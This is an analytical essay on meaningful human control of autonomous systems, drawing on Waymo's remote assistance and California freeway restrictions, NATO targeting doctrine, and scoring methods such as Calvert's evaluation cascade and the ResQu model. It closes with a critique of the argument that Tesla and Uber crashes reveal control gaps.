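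*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites the incident as a reason to doubt that the cars would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, at least for questions of this kind. Software can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, but it has much less to check an answer against when the question is what the sensors have detected. The assistant's formal role was only to give information, but the answer allowed a car that had correctly stopped to proceed.

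The freeway restriction of November 2026 involved nearly everyone else on the map. Potter describes what happened in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

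Road crews and police were the people closest to the cars, and their usual ways of directing traffic did not work. A closed lane stops a driverless car only if the software recognises it as closed. The officer had to block the way with a patrol car. The remote assistants could not reliably make up for this, because they wait for a request and a car that has not detected a problem does not send one.

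Engineers had already tried to fix the problem. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen such cases, and resumed the rides later in the year. Engineers have the most influence over what the cars do at a closure because one software release changes the whole fleet, but their fixes take time and can be wrong. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson said that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions".

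A DMV official is much more distal than a highway patrol officer, but the DMV ended Waymo's driverless freeway trips in California five days after the second incident, without contact with any car. The restriction applied to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo could still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Its managers then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, where the DMV has no authority. To get the restriction lifted, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, so the DMV's next decision depends on the engineers' next fix.

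Under California's 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's hearing background paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When cars from another company, Cruise, blocked emergency vehicles in 2023, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict fleet size, hours, road types or weather, or require a person in the car. The state's Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for robotaxis, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

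Police and emergency officials also gained new ways to intervene, although the DMV is phasing in some of the rules. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an electronic no-go zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars out. An officer who sees a traffic violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer reports a danger of injury. A 2024 state law also provides for remote staff to be able to immobilise a car, which goes well beyond giving advice. These measures would have done little to help the officer on Interstate 280, since a car at 60 mph travels half a mile in 30 seconds.

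### Who decides a military strike

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that most of the decisions relevant to debates about autonomous weapons come before a weapon selects and attacks a target. These debates often focus on the moment of selection and attack. Ekelhof studied NATO doctrine, attended targeting courses and exercises, and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners.

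The process begins with politics. The North Atlantic Council, where NATO's member states are represented, decides that military intervention is necessary and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies. Six phases follow, which overlap in practice:

1. The commander of the joint force turns the political guidance into military objectives, including limits on harm to civilians.
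2. Intelligence staff and planners analyse possible targets, check the information and propose a ranking. Legal and political advisers review the proposals before the commander approves a list.
3. Specialists match a weapon or a non-lethal method to each target and estimate the collateral damage.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns targets to air, land, sea or special forces.
5. Planners in those forces repeat the earlier steps in more detail, and operators then find, track and engage the target.
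6. Staff assess whether the attack was effective and lawful, and their findings feed into the next round of objectives.

Suppose a pilot bombs an ammunition depot. The Council approved military supplies as a type of target. Analysts chose this depot because of how its loss would affect the rest of the enemy's supply system. A lawyer advised that it was a lawful target, a specialist picked a bomb and estimated how many civilians it might harm, and a commander accepted the estimate. The pilot can still hold fire if something looks wrong, but made almost none of the other decisions. Anyone who examined only the pilot's role would miss nearly everyone who determined what the bomb would hit.

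The same mistake can hide a loss of control. If a military replaced its intelligence analysts with software and kept the pilot, a human would still be in the loop, but the software might be choosing the targets. This is why Ekelhof wants the debate to move from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting. Militaries already use software in the third phase to estimate the effects of weapons and collateral damage. Ekelhof also suggests that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. However, a person who can call off a strike at the last moment may have much more control than their share of the work suggests.

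Earlier decisions can't fully replace later ones, because an estimate of collateral damage may be days old when the bomb falls, and a bus may have parked beside the depot since. The six phases also describe only planned attacks. Ekelhof leaves out self-defence, where there is no time for an elaborate process and weapons already act with the least human involvement. Systems such as Patriot and Phalanx can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. A map for one of these systems would include far fewer commanders and lawyers, and more of the control would lie with the engineers who programmed which threats the system responds to and the crew who switched it on.

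Ekelhof draws a more radical conclusion in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a short version of the argument published by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Ekelhof argues that once people see how militaries actually make these decisions, they may find that meaningful human control is not the only or best way to describe the human role. The map shows that control is spread among many people, which is a problem for definitions that require one person to decide on each attack. It doesn't quite establish Ekelhof's conclusion, because tracking and tracing allow for control that is shared in this way.

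### Where to stop

In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, according to the Assembly's background paper. They could stop a car more quickly and reliably than the officer on Interstate 280 could. A map of everyone who affects the system would have to include these activists, the pedestrians the car slows down for, and the voters who elected the legislature, which would make it too broad to help identify who should answer for a crash.

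Calvert and colleagues' definition would narrow the map. It counts as human controllers only individuals or groups who can exert control "in alignment with the tracing condition", that is, who understand the system and their responsibility for it. This excludes the activists and the voters, but also people an analyst needs to include. The assistant who answered "No" in the school bus case may not have understood what the answer would set off. If so, the definition leaves that person off the map, and the analyst misses the weakness she was looking for. The definition doesn't fit the framework's own human row either, since "society" is its most distal entry and society as a whole does not understand driving software. It makes more sense to draw the map first and then check which people on it meet the tracing condition.

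Official procedures are another possible boundary for the map, but they can leave out important work. Analysing a complicated target such as an oil refinery can take many months, so Ekelhof recommends starting in peacetime. NATO's targeting process formally starts only when the Council issues its directive, so this peacetime analysis isn't part of it. Without the analysis, forces may run out of prepared targets within days or weeks and have to improvise. A map that began with the directive would omit the people who determined which targets a commander could consider at the start of a war.

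A better approach is to start with one situation and ask two questions about each candidate. Would a different decision by this person have changed what the system did, through steps the analyst can describe? And should the person have realised that the decision mattered for situations of this kind? For the closure near Burlingame, the answer to both is yes for the engineers who wrote the closure-detection software, the managers who resumed freeway rides after the recall and the officials who oversaw the earlier corrections. A passenger meets only the first test, because choosing another destination would have kept the car away from the closure, but nobody expects a passenger to think about that.

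The activists stay on the map for the streets where they put their cones, which is reasonable because engineers have to plan for them. The second question is a moral one about what people ought to have realised, and analysts will sometimes disagree about the answer. It is still less demanding than tracing, because it includes people who should have understood their role but did not.

An analyst must also decide how finely to divide the people she includes. The single row for "engineers" in the taxi map covers many people who know different things. Calvert and colleagues define "vehicle designers" just as broadly, as any party involved in designing the vehicle or any part of it. Splitting a group is useful when its members can affect the system in different ways. For example, Waymo's ordinary remote assistants and its senior team need separate entries because only the senior team can use the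 2 mph tool.

Outsiders often lack the information to work out how frequently each person affects the system. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars, and Waymo also withheld its ratio of staff to vehicles and its detailed incident logs. Outsiders can describe what a remote assistant can do, but they can't tell whether assistants influence one trip in ten or one in ten thousand.

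## How degrees of control are scored

After identifying the people who affect an autonomous system, an analyst needs some way to measure how much control each of them has. An engineer and a remote assistant both influence what a driverless taxi does around a school bus, but they understand different things about the car and may not feel equally answerable for it. A measure is needed to compare their control, or to compare two designs of the same car.

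### The evaluation cascade

In 2019, Calvert and colleagues proposed a scoring table called the evaluation cascade. It measures how well a system meets the tracing condition, which requires at least one person to understand the system and accept moral responsibility for its behaviour. The analyst scores each candidate for this role from 0 to 5 on each of four aspects.

| Aspect | What the analyst scores |
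|---|---|
| A | Exertion of operational control |
| B | Involvement of a person |
| C | The person's ability to understand and use the system |
| D | The person's ability to understand her moral responsibility for it |

As Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain the calculation, the analyst first finds the highest score that anyone has on each aspect. She then works down from A to D, and at each step she keeps either the new score or the result so far, whichever is lower. If *M(A)* is the highest score on aspect A, and so on, then

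*final score = min( M(A), M(B), M(C), M(D) )*

The final score is therefore the lowest of the four maximums. The order of the aspects changes the running results but not the final score.

The published example is a dual-mode car, which a person can either drive or hand over to the automation. Its running scores were 5 for operational control, 4 for involvement, 2 for understanding and 2 for moral responsibility, so its final score was 2 out of 5. It was easy to establish that something was operating the car and that people were involved, but much harder to find anyone who understood well both how the system behaves in practice and their own responsibility for it. The four scores average 3.25, which would have hidden this weakness. Taking the lowest score makes more sense for tracing, because fully accepting responsibility doesn't make a driver better at predicting what the car will do.

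The rule also hides some high scores. Because a running score can never rise, the last one would still be 2 even if somebody in the chain had scored 5 on responsibility. If a carmaker greatly improved its staff's sense of responsibility, the result would not change until somebody also understood the system better.

Aspect A fits awkwardly with the theory, which allows for meaningful human control when nobody is driving. If only people could score on A, a driverless Level 4 taxi would get 0 on A and therefore a final score of 0. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) avoids this by scoring the human and the robot separately on A and taking the higher score. But almost any working machine will then do well on A, so the score reveals little about people.

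The cascade also leaves out tracking. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon and accepts responsibility for it could score 5 throughout. Verhagen and colleagues note that if Veluwenkamp is right that tracing alone determines who is responsible, an analyst might need to measure only tracing. Measuring only tracing would be enough to identify someone to answer for the weapon, but not to judge whether the weapon responds to the right reasons.

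### An engineer and a driver

The larger problem is that the highest scores on different aspects can belong to different people. In a hypothetical case where A and B are both 5, an engineer understands the car thoroughly but feels almost no responsibility for what it does on the road, while the driver accepts responsibility but hardly understands the car.

| | C: understanding | D: responsibility | Lower of the two |
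|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Highest | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The published rule gives a score of 4, the lower of the 5 and the 4 in the bottom row. Taking each person's lower score first, and then the higher of those, would give 1.

The tracing condition supports the score of 1. Santoni de Sio and colleagues themselves say that at least one agent must have both technical expertise and moral awareness, and *Meaningful human control* (2021) likewise calls for "a proper moral and technical understanding" in at least one relevant person. Neither the engineer nor the driver has both. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a similar case, in which a carmaker's terms and conditions passed all responsibility to the driver. The cascade can give a high score to the kind of failure it is meant to detect.

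Santoni de Sio and colleagues justify taking the highest score by saying that if one person performs perfectly on an aspect, control may already be guaranteed. That is reasonable for operational control, since a car needs only one competent driver at a time. It does not work for understanding and responsibility, which are of little use unless the same person has both.

The published rule has no step for checking whether one person has both qualities. However, it does give every person a score on every aspect, so an analyst can make the correction without collecting anything new:

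*corrected score = min( M(A), M(B), P )*

Here *P* is the highest joint score that any one person gets on C and D, where a person's joint score is the lower of her two scores. Requiring one person to do well on all four aspects would be a mistake, because an engineer who never steers would then score 0, and only drivers could pass. The corrected score can never be higher than the published one, so the dual-mode car's published score of 2 could stay the same or fall.

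The corrected rule already accounts for people sharing what they know, so such sharing is not a reason to keep the original rule. If the engineer warns the driver about the car's weaknesses and the warning works, for example, the driver's own score for understanding goes up.

Institutions are harder to score. If the analyst enters "the carmaker" as a single candidate, it has the engineer's knowledge and perhaps a legal department that accepts liability, so it might score 5 on both aspects. Someone who wanted a better result could therefore get one by merging the two rows. Whether the merged score is fair depends on whether the people who accept responsibility ever hear what the engineers know.

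### Who gives the scores

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the scores as subjective and the table as a compressed version that policymakers and engineers can expand. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether independent raters give the same car the same scores. Such a test would not be difficult. Several raters could score a few systems from the same documents, and a researcher could then measure how far they agree beyond chance. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) calls empirical methods for evaluating meaningful human control "underdeveloped".

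The final score rests on one number, so disagreement between raters affects it more than it would affect an average. If two raters differ by a point on the person who understands a car best, the final score may also change by a point. Taking the highest score also tends to inflate the result, because the more people an analyst includes in the map, the more likely she is to have overrated one of them, and that person's score is the one that counts. The rule also compares scores across aspects, which makes sense only if a 2 for understanding is as bad as a 2 for responsibility, and it is hard to know what would make that true.

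Verhagen and colleagues discussed the cascade with five experts in an online focus group. All five had published on meaningful human control, and four on how to put it into practice. Most found the method valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing, though some thought the method missed parts of the tracing condition. They opposed setting a pass mark because the scores are subjective, and said that designers should aim for the highest score they can get. The method may therefore help a carmaker choose between two designs, but a regulator can't use it to decide whether a car that scores 3 should be on the road. The underlying theory doesn't supply a pass mark either, since it doesn't specify how much control a person needs to be a suitable target for moral responsibility.

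The experts also wanted to see every score, not just the last one. Verhagen and colleagues give an example with two operators of a firefighting robot. An overloaded operator has running scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator's final score is lower, but she lacks only the ability to interact with the robot, which a designer might restore by making it send fewer messages. The inexperienced operator is weak in interaction, understanding and her grasp of her own responsibility.

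Verhagen and colleagues propose replacing some of the judgments with measurements. Their robot explores a burning building, passes morally sensitive decisions to its operator and makes the rest itself. Sometimes it wrongly keeps a sensitive decision, which the operator should then take back. Suppose it wrongly keeps ten, and she takes back six of them along with two decisions that were not sensitive. Her hit rate is 60 percent (6 of 10), and 75 percent of her interventions (6 of 8) were necessary. The experts cared much more about the hit rate, since a needless intervention does less harm than a missed one. A researcher would measure understanding by pausing a simulation at random moments and asking the operator what the robot is doing, and would assess moral responsibility in an interview. Verhagen and colleagues don't say how a hit rate of 60 percent should translate into a score from 0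 to 5, so scoring still requires some judgment.

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 72 people worked with two simulated firefighting agents, one of which left more decisions to them. Meaningful human control was higher with that agent. Participants also took back more decisions when the agents explained the potential consequences. The experiment shows that researchers can detect a difference between designs, but the direction of the difference is unsurprising if involvement counts towards the score. The participants came from a university and the researchers' personal contacts, and professional firefighters might have responded differently.

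### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

The cascade has no separate score for authority, meaning what a person is allowed to do. An engineer might know that her company's software misses some lane closures and feel responsible for the consequences, but have a manager who won't let her delay the release. She could score 5 on both C and D, and the car would score very well because of someone who can't change it.

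In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (2012), Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues use a simple diagram to show how ability, authority, control and responsibility are related, with highly automated cars as the example. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) restates the central idea that the four should be consistent. Roughly, a person should not have to answer for something she lacks the permission or skill to influence.

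Applied to the owner of a Level 2 car, the comparison might look like this:

| Situation | Authority | Ability | Control | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | Full | High | High | Full |
| Automation on, eyes on the road | Full | High | Low, but she can take over | Full |
| Automation on, eyes on her phone | Full | Low | Low | Full |

The owner's ability fell between the last two rows because she looked away. Her responsibility stayed the same, as did the rules, contracts and software. Flemisch and colleagues identify changes in human or machine ability as a key challenge because they may require a transfer of authority and control. A cascade score from before the journey would not show the drop in the owner's ability.

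The comparison also applies to people far from the car. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had more responsibility than authority until its 2026 rules let it restrict a fleet without suspending or revoking the permit.

The comparison can miss a gap in control, because a person's authority, ability, control and responsibility also match when all four are zero. A passenger asleep in a driverless taxi has none of the four with respect to its driving, so the comparison finds no mismatch. If the same were true of everyone else involved, nobody would answer for the taxi. A company could also remove a mismatch by reducing a person's responsibility without giving anyone more control. The comparison therefore needs to be combined with something like tracing, which requires at least one person to be capable of answering for the system. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues later connected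 the four concepts to accountability and meaningful human control in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, and placed the balance between people and AI-based systems within society as a whole.

### The human share in an outcome

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure something narrower. They ask how much of what a system does comes from the human operator and not from the machine. Their Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share as

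*Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)*

*Z* is what the system ends up doing, such as attacking or holding fire. *Y* is everything the machine has sensed, concluded and recommended. *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty about something, measured in bits. *H(Z)* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the probability of one outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. *H(Z | Y)* is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once *Y* is known, which in the model can only come from the human.

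Suppose a weapon labels half the objects it detects "target" and the other half "harmless". An operator decides whether to attack each one, and she follows the machine 90 percent of the time, whichever label it gives. She attacks half the objects, so *H(Z)* is 1 bit. *H(Z | Y)* is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so her share is about 47 percent.

| How often she follows the machine | *H(Z \| Y)* | Her share |
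|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 47% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 0% (she always does the opposite) | 0 | 0% |

The formula measures how unpredictable the human makes the outcome, which is not always the same as how much she decides it. This explains the odd results in the first and last rows. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets a share of 100 percent, although she has exercised no judgment, while one who deliberately reverses every recommendation gets zero, although every outcome is the opposite of what the machine advised.

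Douer and Meyer avoid such cases in their main application by assuming a rational operator who has information of her own, such as an optical view of an object that the machine detects electromagnetically. She knows how good the machine is and weighs its advice accordingly. The crucial quantity is sensitivity, which is how far apart the readings for targets and for other objects lie on average, measured in standard deviations. With one target in every five objects, and with the operator and the designers placing the same values on hits and mistakes, the model gives these results:

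| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost all |
| Equal, both poor | 60–80% |
| Equal, both good | 40–60% |
| More than double | Under 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The operator makes the final decision on every attack in all five rows, but her share falls almost to zero when the machine is much better than she is, because a rational operator would nearly always follow it. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". In the model, her share is also the same whether she has to approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it, as long as there is no time pressure.

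This is a good argument against treating a human signature as proof of human control, but it is less convincing as a measure of *meaningful* control. Douer and Meyer assume that such control requires the person to have some causal responsibility for the outcome, which is in tension with the tracking condition. In their model, a machine three times as sensitive as its operator leaves her less than 10 percent of the responsibility when the two apply similar thresholds for attacking. If their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten, because they weight the outcomes very differently, her share rises to between 40 and 50 percent. Her share therefore grows when the machine stops reflecting her values, and a machine that tracked her reasons perfectly would leave her with hardly any.

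Entropy also doesn't measure what is at stake. Suppose the machine recommends attacking 500 of 1,000 detections. The operator approves 495, stops five attacks that would have killed civilians, and attacks nothing else. Her share is about 4 percent, even though she saved those civilians' lives.

In laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the share of responsibility the model predicts with the share people actually took and the share they felt they had. The model, together with some systematic biases in how people behave, was useful for predicting both behaviour and perceptions. They infer that people working with far more capable systems will have little causal responsibility, even if they formally hold major roles. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) presents the model both as a standard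 for how much responsibility a rational person should take on and as a prediction of how much people do take on. These amounts can differ. For example, someone who underestimates a good machine will rely on it too little, which gives her a larger share of responsibility and worse results. The experiments support the model as a description of how people use advice, but they can't show whether a person with a small share deserves less blame.

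The model also averages over many decisions, so it can't establish how much an operator contributed to a particular accident. Waymo's remote assistants may contribute very little on average, but one wrong answer let a car drive past a school bus. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, have since developed three measures for past events. These still assume that a system's statistical behaviour stays the same and that observers can learn it by watching long enough. Those assumptions fit poorly with a taxi fleet whose software changes every few weeks or months.

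### People who decided earlier

ResQu models one human and one automated module. It counts the engineers' decisions, and a manager's decision to release the machine, as part of the machine. If an operator's share is 5 percent, some of the 95 percent assigned to the machine belongs to the people who chose its sensors and set its threshold for classifying something as a target.

Adding the engineer to the formula as a second human would not fix this. Entropy measures variation, but the threshold she set once is the same in every case the system handles. Knowing it removes no uncertainty about which objects the weapon will attack, so her share would be zero however much depended on her choice. To measure her influence, an analyst would have to compare what the system does with what it would have done under other thresholds she could have chosen.

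A different measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss and reject for their own purposes, makes comparisons of this kind. The counterfactual pivotality model gives each person a responsibility of

*1 / (N + 1)*

where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before her own action would have made the difference. Suppose three managers vote unanimously to release a car, with a majority required, and the car later crashes because of a known fault. One manager's vote alone would not have stopped the release. If one colleague had voted no, it would have, so *N* is 1 and each manager's responsibility is one half. If the driver could have prevented the crash by braking, her *N* is 0 and her responsibility is 1. The numbers need not add up to 1, since one person's responsibility does not reduce another's.

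Douer and Meyer object that this measure is deterministic and describes a single known past event, whereas a designer needs to know what people will contribute on average in an uncertain future. The objection is fair for design. When investigating who was involved in a crash, the measure has the advantage of treating managers, engineers and drivers alike. But it doesn't account for whether the managers knew about the fault, so it can't replace the cascade's scores for understanding and responsibility.

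The cascade can include anyone, but the objective tests that Verhagen and colleagues propose all concern the operator. Some of these tests could also be given to engineers. For example, one expert in the focus group suggested asking an operator to predict what a robot will do in a given situation, then running the situation to check. It is less clear what a score of 5 for understanding would mean for a legislator, who needs to know when a car becomes dangerous but not how its software recognises a traffic cone.

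## What counts as a gap in control

A cascade score describes a system as a whole, but people may control a system in some situations and not in others. A control gap is a situation the system can encounter in which no person satisfies the conditions for meaningful human control. Suppose a car's automated steering cannot follow faded lane markings in low sun. The driver has stopped watching the road because the steering has always worked before, and nobody at the company regards the danger as their responsibility. The gap exists whenever the car is on a road with faded markings in low sun, even if it has never hit anyone.

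A malfunction is different from a control gap. If the steering motor breaks, a part has failed to work as specified, but in low sun every part of this car works as specified. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) points out that ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers only hazards that come from malfunctions, so a car could comply with it and still have a control gap. A malfunction can also happen without a control gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver who has her car checked regularly and drives responsibly, but loses a wheel that nobody could have known was loose. She is not to blame, and the people who designed and serviced the wheel may have understood it well and accepted responsibility for it.

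A responsibility gap can arise only after some harm, when no person can fairly answer for it. If the car hits a cyclist in low sun, investigators might find that a manager read the test results, decided that accidents were the driver's problem and released the car anyway. There was a control gap because she did not accept her responsibility, but there is no responsibility gap, since she deserves blame for not accepting it.

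Burton and colleagues say a liability gap exists when the normal conditions for compensating victims are missing. They give an example from English law, under which an employer usually has to pay if an employed driver carelessly injures someone, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A car that replaces the driver is not a legal person and cannot commit a civil wrong, so this route to compensation disappears and the victim may bear the loss. A law that made insurers pay for every such crash would close the liability gap without making the car any less likely to leave its lane.

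### The argument that cars on sale had a gap

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, argued that partly automated cars already had a control gap. Their argument has five premises:

1. The car cannot handle every situation it meets, so it relies on the driver to watch the road and take over.
2. People who only have to watch cannot do so reliably, whatever the manual or the law demands.
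3. Tracing requires the skill to use a system properly as well as knowledge about it. Drivers therefore fail this condition, even if they realise that others may blame them for a crash.
4. Designers know the car's limits, but their companies use disclaimers to shield themselves from blame. The designers therefore fail the condition too, because they do not fully recognise their own responsibility.
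5. Nobody else is in a position to satisfy it.

It follows that nobody satisfies tracing, and there is a gap. The table below rearranges the paper's summary of an emergency.

| | Driver | Software | Designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has operational control | Not at first; perhaps after taking over | Yes, until the driver takes over | Not applicable |
| Satisfies tracking | No | Not applicable | No |
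| Satisfies tracing | No | Not applicable | No |

Anyone who looks only at operational control, in the first row, will miss the gap. The software steers and brakes until the driver takes over, and it can pass control back whether or not she is ready, so either the software or the driver is operating the car at every moment. The gap appears only in the lower rows, which concern what the people involved understand and accept.

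According to a second table in the paper, the driver might have meaningful human control at SAE Level 0, the driver and the designers at Levels 1 to 3, and the designers alone at Levels 4 and 5. Calvert and colleagues extend their conclusion to all of Levels 1 to 3, which is too broad. The second premise is about people who only watch, so it fits Level 2 best. A Level 1 driver still does part of the driving, and a Level 3 driver doesn't have to supervise.

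### Three crashes

The paper supports its argument with three crashes.

| | Florida, May 2016 | Arizona, March 2018 | California, May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A Tesla hit the side of a lorry's trailer; the Tesla's driver died | An Uber test car hit a pedestrian with a bicycle, who died | A Tesla hit a parked police car; its driver had minor injuries |
| What the automation did | Neither warned nor braked | Detected the pedestrian 6 seconds ahead and determined 1.3 seconds ahead that it needed to brake, but its emergency braking was off | Unknown |
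| What the driver did | Nothing detectable | Was distracted; reacted less than a second before impact | Unknown |

The California case adds little because Calvert and colleagues had only police statements reported in the press, and four of their entries for the case are "unknown" or unconfirmed.

For the Arizona crash, they rely on a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, and give two explanations. In their table, they attribute the crash to the disabled emergency braking and the inattentive operator. In the text, they write that the software detected the pedestrian but dismissed her as an anomaly. The difference matters for control because the first explanation points to whoever disabled the braking, and the second to the engineers who built the detection software.

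They used a preliminary summary from the federal road safety agency for the Florida crash, although the final report, NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), was already out. The Tesla was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway, with Autopilot controlling its steering and speed, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The final report corrects or completes the paper's account in three respects.

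The lorry driver had a duty to yield and did not. The NTSB listed this first in its statement of probable cause, followed by the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods.

Second, no sensor was faulty. The paper's text cites an "impaired sensor" as a cause, although its table correctly says that the system worked as designed. The car's data contain no sign that it identified the lorry as anything, so the common story that it mistook the lorry for sky is doubtful. The road safety agency found no defect. None of the dozen manufacturers it surveyed said that their automatic emergency braking was designed to stop for vehicles crossing the car's path.

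Third, the paper lists the driver's state as unknown, but the car recorded a good deal about his behaviour. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car sensed his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. His last action was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash.

### The driver's wish to arrive safely

These details also bear on tracking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the Tesla responded well to its driver's most proximal reasons. It had taken over the steering when he asked it to, and it would have slowed down if he had braked. But once he stopped steering, only the car could carry out his more distal plan to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry, or that he was in no position to deal with it himself. They call this a control gap because the design let the driver stop pursuing his own plan without ensuring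 that the car would always pursue it for him.

They get one detail wrong when they say that the car had no alternative strategy, such as slowing to a stop, if the driver ignored its repeated warnings to stay alert. Autopilot would stop the car in its lane and turn on the hazard lights if a driver ignored the whole series of warnings. This driver did not ignore them. The car warned him seven times to hold the wheel and went on to sound a chime six times, but it never reached the second, louder chime. Touching the wheel reset the sequence, and he could then let go for one to five minutes, depending on conditions, before the next warning.

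The correction makes their analysis more precise. The car could act on the driver's wish to arrive safely only after it classified him as inattentive. It measured attention by the force of his hands on the wheel, which a driver can apply without looking at the road.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is secure. The manual told drivers to pay full attention, and the braking system was not built for a crossing lorry.

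The crashes cannot establish the second premise, so it depends on psychological research on whether people can supervise automation. The Florida driver did not watch the road, but this does not show that he was unable to. Calvert and colleagues concede that human drivers might have crashed even if they had been in control. This seems unlikely in Florida, where the road was straight, the weather was clear, and each driver could have seen the other for up to 10.4 seconds. The NTSB concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash. The car driver had less time than that to react to the turn itself, because the lorry became an obvious danger only when it began to cross. The possibility is more plausible in Arizona, since a person may not see everything that a car's sensors detect six seconds before impact.

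The third premise extends the tracing condition, which originally required someone to understand the system and her own role. A driver may know that her attention will drift after twenty minutes and still be unable to prevent it. Calvert and colleagues count her as failing the condition because she lacks the ability to do what the system demands. This change is sensible, since her understanding alone will not stop the car, but it means that a knowledgeable and conscientious person can fail the tracing condition.

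The fourth premise is the weakest as stated. A disclaimer records a company's legal position and does not show what its engineers believe, since they may still feel deeply responsible for the product. Calvert and colleagues also acknowledge that not all companies use disclaimers this way, and that the practice mainly suits American-style law. The inference from disclaimer to belief also does not fit the Arizona case, where the person behind the wheel was there to test the car and had not bought it on the company's terms.

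Most designers would satisfy the lenient reading of tracing, so the gap would disappear. Under the stricter reading, evidence about designers' conduct is more useful than evidence about disclaimers.

Such evidence exists for Florida. The Tesla manual said in one place that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for roads "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". The highway near Williston had side roads and private driveways. The car used map data to classify roads, yet it treated this one as a "preferred roadway" and would have let the driver set a speed of up to 90 mph. Tesla therefore knew about the limit and left it to drivers to respect it. Four months after the crash, the company released software that shortened some of the hands-off periods and disabled Autosteer for up to an hour after three warnings. This suggests that people at the company accepted some responsibility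 afterwards and could have made similar changes earlier.

The fifth premise is incomplete because the paper suggests that the authorities that approve vehicles might satisfy tracing, but does not examine them. This makes little difference in the Florida case, because no authority had approved Autopilot as a European one might have. According to the NTSB, American manufacturers decide for themselves when a new technology is ready for sale, and federal standards may follow later.

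The choice of crashes limits the conclusion further. All three were widely publicised, and two were fatal. Calvert and colleagues cite an estimate of one accident per 42,017 miles for automated vehicles, and the vast majority of these accidents happen below 10 mph and cause little or no damage. Trips on which a driver noticed a problem and took over do not appear in crash reports. The three crashes therefore cannot show how often drivers encounter a gap in control, although one well-documented case is enough to show that a gap can exist.

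In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in Florida after his car hit a semitrailer with Autopilot engaged, as NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes. A control gap comes from the combination of a design and a type of situation, so it can recur until someone changes one or the other.

### Replacing responsibility gaps with control gaps

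The Florida crash seems to involve a control gap but perhaps no responsibility gap, since the police cited the lorry driver for failing to yield and others may share the blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and argue that responsibility gaps do not exist. They think some harms are nobody's fault, and that designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest.

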